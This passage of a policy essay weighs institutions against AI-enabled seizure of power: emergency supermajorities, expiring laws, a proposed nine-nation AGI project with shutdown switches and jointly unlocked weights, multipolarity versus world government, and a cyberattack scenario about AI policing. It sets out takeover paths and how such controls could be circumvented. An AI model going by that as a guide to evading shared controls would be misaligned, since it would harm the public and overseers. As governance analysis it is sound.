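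A supermajority requirement also fails to constrain a party that holds a supermajority, as President Bukele's party does in El Salvador. India's experience is more encouraging. After Indira Gandhi's emergency, a 1978 constitutional amendment required both houses of parliament to approve any national emergency by a two-thirds vote within a month, and to renew that approval by the same margin every six months. India declared no national emergency in the following four decades. The higher threshold may have helped, but so may the memory of Gandhi's election defeat.

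Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* extends the idea of expiry dates to every major new law or institution, including international agreements on AI. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Since AI might fit decades of change into a few years, a law could expire once a certain amount of computing has been done, rather than on a fixed date.

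The best precedent for a temporary international agreement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. The permanent agreements capped the American share of the votes, initially about 61 per cent, at 40 per cent. The United States accepted this loss of control, but a satellite network could not have helped it to overpower its partners. A country in control of superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate because it would have that power.

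### One world authority or several powers

Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* describes how a world authority could arise without anyone planning it. Whoever built AGI first would have to decide whose instructions it followed, and the project's board would be the obvious choice. If the AI then improved very quickly, the project might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm every other state. The board would then in effect govern the world, under rules written to manage a research programme.

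One proposal is for several countries to share control of a project to develop AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for nine founding members, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The leaders of all nine would have switches that could shut down the data centres, and the AI would be stored in encrypted parts that six founders would have to unlock together. The arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

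A simple calculation by Forethought supports sharing control. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat, and four of them would have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four would want to is 0.2 to the fourth power, or about one in 600. This assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent. If there were even a 5 per cent chance that a single event, such as a war or a wave of extremism, would turn all the leaders towards autocracy at once, the risk would be at least one in 20, however many countries joined. Half the data centres would also be on American soil, where American troops could disconnect the switches.

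The alternative is to keep several independent powers, so that none can dictate to the rest. Such powers already exist, though nobody planned it that way. Other countries could preserve the balance by strengthening their control over the machines and materials needed to make advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Keeping several powers blocks the last step towards permanent rule better than any of the other proposals, because a dictator with rivals can still lose a war and cannot stop people from seeing how others live. Bryan Caplan likewise guessed that lasting world totalitarianism within the next thousand years is far more likely if the world unites.

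But independent powers can fight one another. The experts' forecast of nuclear war implies a yearly risk of about one in 400. If that risk never changed, the chance of a war that killed more than 10 million people would be 22 per cent within a century and 92 per cent within the thousand years that Caplan considered. The threats that keep one power from dominating the rest, which in Forethought's account include war and the refusal to supply chips, could also set off a conflict.

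Survivors of most wars can rebuild and choose a different government, but people under permanent rule cannot, so someone who cares mainly about the distant future has reason to prefer several powers to one. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept more central control to avoid a nuclear war. This trade-off is less severe if rivals can lower the risk of war through hotlines and limits on AI that each can verify. These measures seem better than a world authority, at least until someone can show how to remove a bad one. A coalition of democracies would be a reasonable compromise as long as it had strong rivals and its powers actually expired.

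### A cyberattack and a request for AI policing

Suppose a cyberattack stops bank payments and shuts down hospital computers in three cities. The president declares an emergency and asks to deploy AI policing nationwide. The system would merge everyone's phone, travel and bank records, flag suspects and send armed drones after them. The president's party holds 165 of the 300 seats in parliament.

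In a country that has adopted the proposals, engineers start to repair the networks at once, because that needs no special power. Auditors have already examined the police AI, which comes from two companies. The opposition's analysts study the attack with a model as good as the government's. They find that the attack spread through hospital software and probably came from abroad, so tracking the whole population would do little to stop it. A judge allows the police to search the records of named suspects in the three cities. Using the armed drones requires three approvals, and the judge and the opposition's representative refuse theirs.

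On the ninth day, the interior minister orders the police AI to locate the leaders of the opposition, saying they "may have links" to the attackers. The AI refuses because there is no warrant, and reports the order to a parliamentary committee. After 21 days, the president's party extends the emergency with its own 165 votes. Three months later, another extension needs 180 votes, and the opposition will not provide the other 15. The emergency powers end, and the police have to delete the records they gathered under them.

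In a country without these institutions, one company supplies the AI under a contract that permits all lawful uses, and the ministry's own lawyers decide what is lawful. Parliament learns about the attack from a summary written by the ministry's AI. The policing system covers the whole country within weeks. When the minister asks where the opposition's leaders are, he gets an answer in seconds, and nobody outside the ministry knows he asked. The president renews the emergency each year with a short notice. The next election goes ahead on time, but the police know who is planning and paying for each rally, and they detain the organisers the night before.

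The safeguards in the first country could still fail. If the attackers were at home and preparing to strike a fourth city, the narrower search might miss them. A party with 180 seats could renew the emergency indefinitely. With only 165 seats, the president's party could still pass an ordinary law that let the police track anyone without a warrant, and the AI would then comply with the minister's order. To prevent that, the country would need a constitutional right to privacy that 165 votes could not remove, and judges willing to enforce it.
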